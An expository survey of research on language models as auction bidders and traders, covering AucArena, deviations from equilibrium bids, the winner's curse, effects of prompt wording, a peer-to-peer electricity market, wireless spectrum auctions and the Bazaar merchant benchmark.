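A single sealed bid needs no memory. An auction of many items does, because money spent on one item is no longer available for the next. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, built the AucArena benchmark around this problem, and its loop has four stages:

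1. Before the auction, the model writes a plan and gives every item a priority from 1 to 3.
2. During the sale of an item, it gives its reasons and then either raises the bid or withdraws.
3. After the sale, it updates a short record of its remaining budget, each bidder's profits and who won what.
4. It then revises its plan and priorities for the remaining items.

The record was necessary because models in 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once. It also exposed errors, of which GPT-4 made the fewest, at a rate of 0.21%. The auctioneer program corrected wrong records before the next item, so the benchmark measures planning with accurate records. A bidder working alone would carry its mistakes into later bids.

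Each auction had three bidders and ten items, two at each starting price from $1,000 to $5,000. Every item was worth twice its starting price, but the bidders saw an estimate 10% above the true value. An item that started at $1,000 was worth $2,000 but had an estimate of $2,200, so a bidder who trusted the estimate could pay too much. Unlike the oil companies in the earlier example, the bidders here all had the same error in their estimates.

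Budgets were $20,000 or $40,000. The starting prices add up to $30,000, so a bidder with the smaller budget could not buy everything even without competition. The item order was random, cheapest first, or most expensive first. Two of the three bidders were always GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the third was the model under test. Chen and colleagues ran each setting ten times and ranked the bidders with TrueSkill, a rating system from online games.

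GPT-4 generally outperformed the other language models, but the fixed-increment rule bidder beat most of them in most settings. The auction design probably helped the rule bidder, since every item had the same ratio of value to starting price and a bidder could do well by making the smallest permitted raise up to a sensible limit. Several models stopped bidding too early. Llama-2-13B withdrew every time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with $15,000 left, withdrew from an item that started at $5,000 and that it valued at $11,000, on the grounds that it could not afford to compete.

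Four graduate students also played, each against the two fixed models and with a budget of $20,000. The table gives average profits.

| Order of items | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $8,713 | $3,325 | $7,238 |
| Cheapest first | $7,525 | $2,875 | $10,863 |
| Most expensive first | $8,288 | $950 | $10,025 |

The students earned more than GPT-4-Turbo when the items came in order of price, and less when the order was random. Four players are too few to establish a general difference, but Chen and colleagues saw the students save money for the valuable items at the end, which is consistent with their higher earnings when cheap items came first.

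To test whether planning helped, Chen and colleagues entered three copies of the same model in one auction. One used the full loop, revising its plan as the auction went on, one kept its first plan, and one had no plan. Updating the plan improved performance, but an outdated plan was sometimes worse than none, especially with the $40,000 budget, when bidders could afford to buy whatever came up. GPT-4 also acted on its revisions. The correlation between an item's priority and the number of bids GPT-4 made on it was 0.37 for the initial plan and 0.63 for the plan just before that item's sale. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 0.18 and 0.15.

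These models are long out of date, so AucArena's rankings are weak evidence about current ones, but the loop is still in use. For instance, the LLM merchants in the Bazaar benchmark keep notes on what each customer seems to want. AucArena also shows how much the wording of the objective matters. It told bidders to seek the highest profit "compared to all other bidders". Unlike an instruction simply to maximise profit, this gives a bidder reason to drive up a rival's price even when doing so lowers its own profit.

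### How far single bids are from equilibrium

Single sealed-bid auctions have an exact benchmark for a good bid, which AucArena lacks. The most systematic comparison with that benchmark is in the September 2026 version of Shah and colleagues' paper. It tests three large models that answer without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), one reasoning model (GPT-5-mini) and one small model (Llama-3-8B). Each auction normally had three bidders, all run by the same model and each with its own value. The bidders received no feedback from earlier auctions.

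The seven settings differ in their auction rules and in the type of value bidders have. Two are first-price and second-price auctions with independent private values from 0 to 49. Another three are a sealed second-price auction, an open clock auction that shows when rivals leave, and a closed clock auction that does not. These three use "affiliated" private values, which have a shared component, so a bidder with a high value can expect its rivals to have high values too. The last two are first-price and second-price auctions with common values. The table gives the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

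| Setting | Humans | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, private | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, affiliated | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Open clock, affiliated | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | too few bids | no bids | too few bids |
| Closed clock, affiliated | 5.8 | 0.5 | too few bids | 1.3 | no bids | too few bids |
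| First-price, common | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

The common-value rows use a different scale and are comparable only with each other. In the private-value rows, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory prescribes. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction is two-thirds of the bidder's value, so a bidder with a value of 30 should bid 20. GPT-5-mini did this consistently. GPT-4o's average error was about $4.50 in the first-price auction and about $2.10 in the second-price auction.

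Shah and colleagues reconstructed the bids behind the human column from summary statistics, because the original experiments did not publish individual bids. The human figure for first-price auctions also comes from groups of five, whereas the models bid in groups of three, so the percentage errors are not directly comparable. The equilibrium bid is 80% of value with five bidders and 67% with three, so bidding full value counts as an error of 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. The paper describes the reconstructed human bids as essentially at value, but GPT-4o, with a similar percentage error, lowered its bids below value by roughly half as much as theory calls for.

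In second-price auctions, GPT-4o and Gemini also erred in the opposite direction from humans. About 92% of the human bids that differed from value were above it. Among model bids that were off by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude tended to bid too high. In first-price auctions, the three large models without extended reasoning mostly bid too high, as people do.

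The paper's conclusion has changed considerably. An earlier version, *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), reported that models reasoning step by step agreed with the experimental literature and bid much like risk-averse people. Risk aversion can explain high bids in a first-price auction, because a higher bid makes winning more likely, but not low bids in a second-price auction, where bidding one's value is best for anyone who prefers more money to less. The current version claims only that the three large models had trouble with roughly the same auction formats as people do. For GPT-4o, this held in eight of the ten pairwise comparisons of the five private-value settings.

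### One rule of thumb for several auctions

Bidding the same fraction of value in every format explains much of why a model bids too high in one format and too low in another. A bidder who always bids 85% of its value bids above the equilibrium in a three-bidder first-price auction and below it in a second-price auction. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o by adding a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. The equilibrium bid there is above value, and with three bidders it is twice the value.

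| Format | Equilibrium bid, three bidders | GPT-4o's average bid | Plans that mention bidding below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 67% of value | 82% | 66% |
| Second-price | 100% | 88% | 68% |
| Third-price | 200% | 88% | 60% |

The most common plan in the second-price auctions was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but it gains nothing when the price depends on another bidder's bid. GPT-4o could have worked this out from the rules in its prompt, but it used nearly the same plan from one auction to the next.

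Newer models rarely make this mistake when the auction is described in the standard way. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions, and the average error was only 3 cents on values of up to $49. Many of the models' plans contained a correct argument for bidding one's value.

The problem returned in a more sophisticated form when one prompt described the same second-price auction in terms of a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else. A bidder who bid more than that would win and pay that price. The description is accurate, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In 145 plans, most of them written in response to this prompt, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and bid two-thirds of its value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5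 models were unaffected. A capable model can do the mathematics correctly for the wrong auction, and a reader who checks only the derivation might not notice.

### Changing the auction or the prompt

In an ascending clock auction, a bidder doesn't have to decide how far below its value to bid. In Shah and colleagues' affiliated-value auctions, GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7% with sealed bids to below 1% with either clock format. Claude and Gemini also improved in the one clock format for which each had enough data, although each model's result is based on just 46 bids.

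Clock auction data can make a bidder look better than it is, because they don't show when the winner would have left. A bidder who would stay too long is more likely to win, so its mistake may go unrecorded. Zhu and colleagues examined the logs of their own clock auctions and found no bidder that stayed materially past its value, so their data do not appear to hide many such mistakes.

Their comparison also shows that the improvement does not depend on extra information. Values were independent and the clock did not reveal when rivals left, so bidders had no more information than in the sealed auction. All four models in the main experiment still bid closer to their values on average.

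| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock auction requires many more calls to the model. With steps of $0.50, a bidder with a value of $30 may have to answer about 60 times instead of once. Advertisers and traders also usually cannot choose the auction format. Changing the prompt is easier, and Zhu and colleagues tried 20 variations in sealed second-price auctions. The table shows results for six of them, averaged over the four models.

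| Addition to the prompt | Average error without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The outcomes of winning and losing, set out as two paths | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| A statement that all bidders are rational and know this of each other | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| An instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
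| A question about what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| A risk-averse personality | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two additions gave the models a useful fact about the rules and helped the most among those planned as main tests. Their effects are statistically significant individually, but just miss the usual threshold after correction for all 20 variations. A stricter check that compares whole models does not confirm the effects, though it has little statistical power with only four models. The evidence that prompts can change bids substantially is stronger than the evidence that any one of these added sentences will work on another model.

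Asking for more reasoning was less reliable. With the worst-case instruction, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but bids hardly changed. The statement about what the bid decides improved bids, although none of the 600 plans repeated the idea. Engineers testing a new prompt therefore have to measure the bids, because the plans can change even when the bids don't.

Asking about rivals probably hurt because a second-price bidder with a private value doesn't need to predict their bids. The question encouraged models to lower their bids in response to competition that should have made no difference. A first-price bidder does need to forecast rival bids, so this result is no reason to leave rivals out of the prompt in first-price auctions.

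In a separate test, Shah and colleagues described a sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would leave a clock auction. This wording cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%. But it raised the error of Gemini, the most accurate of the three with the ordinary description, from 5.0% to 9.3%.

### The winner's curse

GPT-5-mini's near-perfect bidding did not extend to common-value auctions. All five models that Shah and colleagues tested made substantial errors in these auctions and, like people, did worse under first-price than second-price rules.

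The item was worth between 20 and 29, but each bidder saw a signal that could be up to 20 too high or too low. A signal of 45 therefore had to be at least 16 too high, and a signal of 5 at least 15 too low. The highest of four signals exceeds the true value by 12 on average, and the highest of seven exceeds it by 15, so a bidder with more rivals should make a larger correction. The table shows how GPT-4o's winning bidders did.

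| Number of bidders | First-price: winner's average profit | First-price: winners who made a profit | Second-price: winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 |

In the first-price auction, the bidder with the highest of four signals would have lost 12 on average by bidding that signal. GPT-4o's winners lost only 2.54, so they bid well below their signals, but not far enough below to avoid a loss. A bidder who knew the possible range of values could have guaranteed no loss by bidding 20.

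*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports similar behaviour in mixed groups. ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid in common-value auctions against programs that simulated human bidders, some of which played the equilibrium strategy. When their estimates were high, the language models reduced their bids but still suffered from the winner's curse. When their estimates were low, they adjusted too little for the chance that the estimates were too low. No people took part in the experiments, and real people may respond differently from the programs.

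The same paper found that feedback from earlier auctions made the winner's curse less severe. Shah and colleagues found no such learning when GPT-4o played 15 rounds of private-value auctions, even though the prompt included the full transcript and asked the model to learn from it. In the first-price format, its average error was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. In the second-price format, its average error rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, but the difference could easily be chance.

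The kind of feedback may explain part of the difference. When a bidder wins a common-value auction and overpays, its history shows a loss. A first-price bidder that bids 82% of its private value profits every time it wins, so its history contains no losses to indicate that it bids too high. To find the error, it has to calculate what lower bids would have earned in earlier rounds. Multiplicative weights and similar algorithms do this automatically after every round, but a language model does it only if its own reasoning or the prompt leads it to. The two studies also used different models and auctions, so this explanation remains untested.

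### From one auction to many

How well a single good bid predicts repeated play depends on the auction format. A model that bids its private value in one second-price auction can do the same in the next hundred, even if demand or its rivals' strategies change. The exceptions are auctions where a budget links the rounds or where rivals respond to its bids. In a first-price auction, the right bid depends on how rivals bid, and the equilibrium formula gives the right bid for only some of the ways they might.

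Sometimes the formula still works against rivals who make mistakes. Suppose two rivals each bid 82% of their values, as GPT-4o did on average. A third bidder's best reply is still two-thirds of its own value, because its chance of winning rises with the square of its bid, as it does in equilibrium. This would earn it about 22% more than copying its rivals. But in the earlier two-bidder example, the formula still gave 40 after the rival raised its bids, when the best reply had become 55. A model that had only memorised the formula would score perfectly in a single auction against equilibrium bidders but fail to respond to this change.

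GPT-5-mini's results cannot rule this out, because its rivals were copies of itself that followed the same formula, and it received no feedback about them. Its low error shows that it can work out or recall the right strategy from a complete description of the auction. The limits of equilibrium bidding are even clearer in common-value auctions, where beating a habitual overbidder means that the rival's estimate was particularly low, so the item is likely worth less than if the losing rival had been cautious. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found that the Nash strategy may no longer be the best reply to aggressive LLM bidders, and that larger auctions and greater uncertainty weaken it further.

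There is some evidence that models consider whether rivals can respond to their bids. Shah and colleagues simulated an eBay-style auction with three GPT-4o bidders and ten bidding periods. With a fixed closing time, the eventual winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. When a late change of leader extended the auction, this happened in only 2 of 30. The prompts described the rules without recommending a strategy. Late bidding makes sense under a fixed deadline because rivals have no time to reply, but it loses that advantage when the deadline moves. The test covered only one auction at a time and gave the models no chance to learn how particular rivals behave.

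Repetition can also make it profitable to bid far from the one-shot equilibrium, which may be a mistake in a single auction. Two bidders with the same known value, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, earn little or nothing in the one-shot equilibrium. Over many rounds, both would earn more by keeping their bids low, provided that neither takes advantage of the other. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) uses this setting to test how prompt wording affects LLM bidders. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports that in repeated Dutch auctions, where bidders decide when to accept a posted offer, LLMs coordinated without communicating when there were few of them and returned to competitive behaviour as their number grew.

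## A repeated energy market: quick starts, new tariffs and rising prices

GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory prescribes when it was given a complete description of a single private-value auction. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub gave the same model a longer task, trading electricity with the same neighbours for 100 rounds. Ten households have power to sell and ten need to buy it. Households that do not trade with a neighbour buy from the grid at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour or sell to it at 10, so each kilowatt-hour traded between neighbours creates a surplus of 10 cents.

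The study compares an LLM trader with the epsilon-greedy and random bidders described earlier. The LLM trader reads the current tariffs and the results of previous rounds. In some experiments all 20 households use the same method, and in others the three methods compete.

Researchers had already used bandits in markets like this one. Zhao and Liu (2020), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Double-side Auctions for Peer-to-peer Energy Trading*, simulated 2,000 buyers and 2,000 sellers over 300 days. Each household used one of four bandit algorithms to choose among 15 prices. Trading volume eventually settled, and an auction with a single clearing price produced more trade than two alternatives. Zhao and Liu point out that such a settled market is not generally a Nash equilibrium, since some traders might still gain by changing their strategy. *Auction Design through Multi-Agent Learning in Peer-to-Peer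 Energy Trading* (2021) compared four auction designs and found that two generally performed well, including the k-double auction, which Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub also use.

### How the market sets its price

The k-double auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and the last pair that can trade sets one price for everyone. The number k determines where the price lies between that pair's bid and ask, and this study uses the midpoint. A smaller example market has four households on each side, each trading one kilowatt-hour.

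| Rank | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | Trade |
| 2 | 17 | 13 | Trade |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | Trade, and set the price |
| 4 | 13 | 17 | No trade |

The price is 15.5 cents. Three buyers each save 4.5 cents compared with the grid, and three sellers each earn 5.5 cents more than the grid would pay them. The fourth buyer pays the grid 20 cents and the fourth seller receives 10, so the market misses a quarter of the possible surplus.

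The third seller could ask 16 instead of 15, which would raise the price to 16 and earn the seller another half a cent. But if it asked 16.5, it would no longer match the third buyer's bid and would lose its whole gain of 5.5 cents. The first seller, by contrast, could raise its ask from 12 to 15 without affecting the price or its own profit. A trader can therefore make an offer far from the clearing price and see nothing in its results to suggest a better one.

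### Trading from the first round

The LLM traders completed many trades from the first round, while the bandits needed about 40 rounds to reach a similar volume. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub count each round as a day, so they describe the difference as about 40 days of poor trading. They also acknowledge that the two methods performed about equally well once the bandits had learned.

The bandits start slowly because they have no information about any price and all have to explore at the same time. Their early rounds resemble random bidding, which in a market of this size completes half of the possible trades on average. If all 20 offers are ranked from highest to lowest, the buyers in the top half can trade with the sellers in the bottom half, and these two groups are always the same size. On average, five of the ten buyers are in the top half, so five pairs trade.

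This also gives a rough upper limit on what the quick start is worth. Suppose each trade is for one kilowatt-hour, LLM traders complete all ten trades every day, and bandits do no better than random for the full 40 days. The bandits then miss five trades a day, each worth 10 cents, for a total loss of $20, or $1 per household. The true difference would be smaller because the bandits improve over that time. A household would have to weigh this gain against the cost of running a language model every round, including the rounds after the bandits have caught up.

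A designer could also give the bandits a better start by letting them practise in a simulated market first, since the tariffs and the auction rule are known beforehand. More simply, every household could offer the midpoint of the two tariffs. If all 20 did so, they would complete all ten trades at 15 cents from the first day. This rule would do worse against other strategies, because a buyer who always bids 15 cents cannot buy when the market price is 18. But comparing the all-LLM market with this baseline would show how much of the quick start requires a language model.

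A comparison with reinforcement learning is also missing. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Automated Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading*, Qiu and colleagues (2021) developed a reinforcement-learning method for double auctions among households. During training, each household's program uses public market information in place of the other households' private observations and actions. The method outperformed a zero-intelligence strategy and several other reinforcement-learning methods. Training still takes time, but a designer can do much of it before the market opens. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub leave it to future work to check whether reinforcement learning starts as slowly as their bandit.

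### When both tariffs rise

In the second experiment, a third of the traders used each method. After the bandits had learned the original market, both tariffs rose by 7 cents, so the grid now paid 17 cents and charged 27. The LLM traders completed about as many trades as before and earned a similar surplus. The bandits did much worse and fell below the random traders.

Both methods that coped with the change received the new tariffs directly. The LLM's prompt included them, and the random trader's software moved its range from 10–20 to 17–27. The bandit still had a list of prices in cents, each with its average reward from the old market. The experiment therefore shows that an LLM can use an announced tariff change, which is useful in practice because grid tariffs are usually public. It doesn't test whether an LLM can detect an unannounced change.

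A small change to the bandit would let it use the same announcement. Its options could be fractions of the distance between the tariffs instead of fixed prices:

offer = feed-in tariff + fraction × (retail price − feed-in tariff).

In the old market, the grid pays sellers a feed-in tariff of 10 cents and charges buyers 20, so an offer of 16.5 cents is 65% of the way between the two. If the bandit's offers are scaled to this range, the same option becomes an offer of 23.5 cents when the tariffs rise to 17 and 27. A buyer who trades at that option's price saves 3.5 cents in either market. If the other traders adjust in the same way, everything the bandit has learned remains valid. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub already scale the bandit's rewards to the tariff range, so scaling its offers too would be a natural step.

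The bandit may also have been unable to relearn, because the traders entered the new market "without any additional training or parameter updates". An LLM trader can still adapt under this rule, since it reads a new prompt each round. A bandit adapts only by updating its averages, so if the rule also covered those averages, the bandit could not learn in the new market. The result would then show that its old prices work badly there, but not how long a bandit that could learn would need to find better ones.

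The harm should have fallen mainly on the bandit buyers. One that still bids 16 cents will almost never trade, because even the grid now pays sellers 17. A bandit seller that still asks 15 should do well, because its low ask puts it near the front of the ranking and it receives the clearing price, which might be 22. The reported averages combine buyers and sellers, so they don't show whether this happened. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub also discuss the tariff results without stating how many runs the averages cover or how much the runs differed. The 20 traders in a market can't be counted as independent tests, because each trader's result depends on the others' offers.

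A change in the weather would be a harder test than a uniform rise in tariffs. If clouds left only six households with power to sell and ten still wanted to buy, the buyers would have to compete, and the best offer would move much closer to the retail price. Neither a bandit that had learned to offer 65% of the range nor a household using the midpoint rule would adjust automatically. An LLM trader would adjust only if it detected the shortage from its prompt or the results and inferred the effect on the price.

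### Why 15 cents is not the only equilibrium

With LLM traders in every role, the clearing price climbed from about 14 cents to about 18 over the 100 rounds and had not settled by the end. The rise cuts a buyer's gain from 6 cents to 2 and gives the other 4 cents to the seller, but it doesn't reduce total surplus as long as the same trades go through. In the bandit market, by contrast, surplus grew mainly because the traders completed more trades.

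Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub treat 15 cents as the Nash equilibrium and the climb to 18 as a departure from it. A price of 15 divides the surplus equally, which makes it an obvious compromise, but it is only one of many equilibria. Suppose ten buyers and ten sellers each want to trade one kilowatt-hour, and everyone knows the tariffs. If all 20 offer the same price p, anywhere from 10 to 20, they all trade at p. Each trader has two ways to deviate:

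- A buyer who bids less than p loses the trade and has to pay the grid 20. A buyer who bids more still pays p, because the tenth-highest bid, which helps set the price, is still p.
- A seller who asks more than p loses the trade and receives only 10 from the grid. A seller who asks less still receives p, because the tenth-lowest ask is still p.

No trader gains by changing only their own offer, so p is a Nash equilibrium whether it is 11, 15 or 18. *Mixed Equilibria in Simultaneous-Offers Bargaining* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2005) describes the same range of equilibria for one buyer and one seller who know each other's values. It also describes equilibria in which the traders randomise their offers and sometimes miss a trade that would have benefited both.

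The problem remains when traders have private information. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value, and proved that there are many equilibria for a class of beliefs about the other trader.

Supply and demand do not single out 15 cents either, since ten households want to sell and ten want to buy at any price between 10 and 20. But an eleventh buyer would push the price up to 20, because at any lower price one buyer would be left out and would gain by bidding slightly more than the others. Similarly, competition from an eleventh seller would push the price down to 10. So if the amounts that households trade vary, an experimenter has to check whether a high price just reflects a shortage of power.

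When the two sides are balanced, the equilibrium calculation does not determine how the traders should divide the surplus. A price of 18 is worse for buyers than 15, but it is no further from equilibrium. It is more useful to ask why identical language models on opposite sides of the market moved towards a division that favoured the sellers.

### What could push the price up

Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub attribute the rise to sellers who exploit the buyers' outside option, which is to buy from the grid at 20 cents. A buyer is better off accepting any price below that, and sellers can learn this from earlier rounds and ask for more.

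However, the sellers have an outside option too. A seller who fails to trade gets only 10 cents from the grid, so buyers could use the same reasoning to push the price down. Explaining the rise also requires showing why the sellers' pressure was stronger.

The possible losses suggest that it should have been stronger only while the price was low. If one trader in the pair that sets the price changes its offer by 1 cent in its own favour and the two still trade, the price moves by half a cent. If they don't trade, that trader loses its whole gain. At a price of 14, a seller risks 4 cents to earn an extra half a cent, which is worthwhile if the chance of losing the trade is below 0.5/4.5, or about 11%. The table gives this limit for both sides.

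| Current price | Highest risk worth taking for the seller | Highest risk worth taking for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cents | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| 15 cents | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 18 cents | 5.9% | 20.0% |

At 14 cents, the seller has less to lose than the buyer and can be bolder, which fits the early rise. Above 15, the buyer has less to lose. At 18 cents, it saves only 2 cents by trading, so it risks little by holding out for a better price, while the seller would risk 8 cents. If both sides responded to these incentives in the same way, the price would tend to move back towards 15.

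The continued rise may be due to how the two outcomes look in a prompt. A buyer who fails to trade pays 20 cents, which looks like a cost, while a seller who fails to trade still receives 10 cents, which looks like income. A model might try harder to avoid the first, even though both traders have missed a gain. An experimenter could test this by describing both results as gains relative to trading with the grid. If the rise disappeared, the wording would be a better explanation than the buyers' outside option.

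The individual offers would also help explain why the price rose. When everyone offers the same price, no seller can raise it alone, because a higher ask matches no bid. For the price to rise, some buyers must also bid above it. If sellers raised their asks first and buyers followed after losing trades, that would support the paper's explanation. If buyers raised their bids first, perhaps to make sure of a trade, the sellers may only have been responding to them.

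Further experiments could start separate markets with price histories of 12, 15 and 18 cents, to show whether prices rise from every starting point or mostly stay where they begin. Another could raise only the retail price, from 20 to 24 cents, which would increase what a buyer loses by failing to trade. If the buyers' outside option is causing the rise, market prices should then climb further. A third could put LLM sellers against buyers that follow a fixed rule, and then reverse the roles, to separate the behaviour of the LLM sellers from that of the LLM buyers.

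Each of these experiments needs many separate markets. Prices in successive rounds depend on each other, so 100 rounds in one market provide far less evidence than 100 markets. A price that moved up or down at random by 0.4 cents each round would typically end about 4 cents from where it started after 100 rounds, so a single climb from 14 to 18 cents could happen by chance.

The price of 18 cents is also weak evidence of collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) proposes several tests for collusion among bidders that learn, including whether a bidder could earn more in the short term by changing its strategy but refrains from doing so. In the balanced market with everyone offering 18 cents, no seller could earn more this way. Each already sells all its power and would gain no customers by lowering its ask, so the sellers could keep the price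 at 18 cents without threatening to punish anyone.

### The same model in wireless auctions

Two studies of wireless networks by some of the same researchers reach a different conclusion about who benefits from LLM bidders. In these auctions, phones or cars bid for radio channels from a base station. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part, a rule known as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. For a single item, this is the second-price auction, so truthful bidding is best in a single round without a budget limit. A bidder with a fixed budget for many rounds may do better by saving some of its money.

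*Large Language Models as Bidding Agents in Repeated HetNet Auction* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 users and three base stations with four channels each. Every user had a budget of 15 units for the whole simulation, which lasted 10 to 40 rounds. A user's value for a channel rose each time it failed to get one, up to a limit. Most users were "myopic" and bid their full value at the station offering them the best data rate. One "greedy" user estimated its chance of winning from past prices and chose the station and bid with the highest expected profit in the current round. One user used GPT-5-mini.

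The LLM user earned more than the greedy user and the average myopic user, and its lead grew as the simulation became longer. It also obtained about 15% more channels. The paper attributes these results to the LLM user's ability to save money for later rounds, when many rivals had spent their budgets and prices were lower.

The LLM's profit advantage disappeared when most of the other users were greedy. It then earned about as much as the best greedy users, and some greedy users earned more. It still obtained more channels, roughly 10% more in the longer simulations. The paper suggests that greedy rivals made prices more volatile and harder to predict. As in the price competition that Bichler and colleagues studied, the LLM's value depended heavily on its opponents.

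Neither rival strategy was designed to make a budget last. The greedy rule uses past prices but considers only the profit from the current round. The myopic and greedy users also had to bid and pay an entry fee in every round, whereas the LLM could wait for a better opportunity. A bidder that can skip difficult rounds tends to score higher on bid precision, the share of bids that win and one of the paper's main measures, even if its bids are no better. The comparison would have been fairer with a simple pacing rule and a greedy user that could skip rounds.

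*Strategic Bidding in 6G Spectrum Auctions with Large Language Models* (Lotfi and Ghrayeb, 2026) used a smaller market to separate the budget's effect from the auction's. Sixteen users competed for six channels over 20 rounds. One always bid its true value, one used GPT-5-mini, and the other 14 followed a shading rule that starts from the last clearing price and moves towards the user's full value as the user's losses accumulate.

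When users received new budgets every round, the LLM won about as often and earned about as much as the truthful bidder. This is reassuring because, in theory, no strategy can beat truthful bidding when the rounds are independent. When users had a fixed budget of 15 units for all 20 rounds, the LLM clearly earned more. On average, the truthful bidder's last win came around round 4, the shading bidders' around round 12 and the LLM's around round 17.

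The researchers had changed the LLM's prompt for the fixed-budget test, instructing it to maximise its total profit while "never exhausting the budget before the last episode". The model still had to decide how much to bid, but it did not have to work out that it should save money. The truthful bidder received no equivalent rule. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5-mini can follow an instruction to pace its spending, but not whether it does so better than ordinary pacing software. Neither wireless study reports how many simulation runs its averages cover.

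Lotfi and Ghrayeb also ran fixed-budget markets in which every user had the same strategy. The users earned the most when they were all LLM bidders, and the base station earned much less than it did from truthful bidders. The buyers in this wireless market therefore gained at the seller's expense, the opposite of what happened in the energy market.

The difference in design is a plausible explanation. The energy market has language models on both sides, whereas the base station sets a fixed minimum price and otherwise applies the auction rule, so it cannot respond when the buyers become more careful. The buyers' instruction to save money also reduces competition in the early rounds. Their budgets total 240 units, which is the most the base station can receive, so any money left unspent at the end is lost revenue. These experiments give no reason to expect that LLM bidders will generally raise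 prices or favour sellers.

### Running the bidder at home

A household's trading record can reveal when it has spare power, when it needs more, and perhaps when people are at home. A household that uses GPT-5-mini sends the information in each prompt to an outside company. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub cite research on smaller language models, including work on running them on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They also cite work on differential privacy, which covers methods that add random noise so that a result reveals little about any one person.

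A model on a home device could keep the household's records from the provider, but the offers would still go to the market operator. The model might also bid less well. Llama-3-8B, the small model that Shah and colleagues tested, was far less accurate than GPT-5-mini in private-value auctions. The energy results for GPT-5-mini may not hold for a small model, which would need to be tested in the same market. A bandit or a midpoint rule has a practical advantage because either can run on very simple hardware without sending a prompt to anyone.

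Slow responses matter little when rounds are a day apart, but they are a much greater obstacle in the wireless auctions, where a new round begins whenever the radio channel's quality is likely to have changed. For a moving car, rounds can be milliseconds apart, while a hosted language model usually takes seconds to answer. The wireless researchers acknowledge the delay and expect smaller, faster models to reduce it.

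## Hidden preferences, adaptive rivals and an unannounced change in demand

The LLM traders in the energy market could read the new tariffs in their prompts. In the Bazaar benchmark, which Ahmed and colleagues built at the payments company Visa, nobody announces the change in demand. An LLM merchant sells to 24 customers whose tastes it cannot see, and half of them begin to want something different partway through the game. (A double-auction benchmark listed on Ecosyste.ms has the same name but is unrelated.)

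### How Bazaar works

Each product has three attributes, A, B and C, at levels from 0 to 4. The abstract names keep a model from relying on prior knowledge of real products. In every round, each customer holds a sealed-bid auction in which the LLM merchant and its three rivals each offer one product at one price. The customer takes the offer with the highest value minus price. The winner receives the price it asked, so the merchant faces the first-price bidder's problem in reverse, where a higher price earns more from a sale but makes the sale less likely.

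Every product costs $70 to make, plus an amount for each attribute that rises with the attribute's level. The LLM merchant is a generalist, with a 25% discount on the cost of all three attributes. Each rival specializes in one attribute, with a 60% discount on its cost and no discount on the others. It always offers the top level of that attribute and nothing else. The rivals adjust only their margins, using the rule described earlier. The LLM merchant usually cannot beat a rival at its own product, but it can win with combinations that no rival sells. Four customers care mainly about one attribute, 12 about two and eight about all three.

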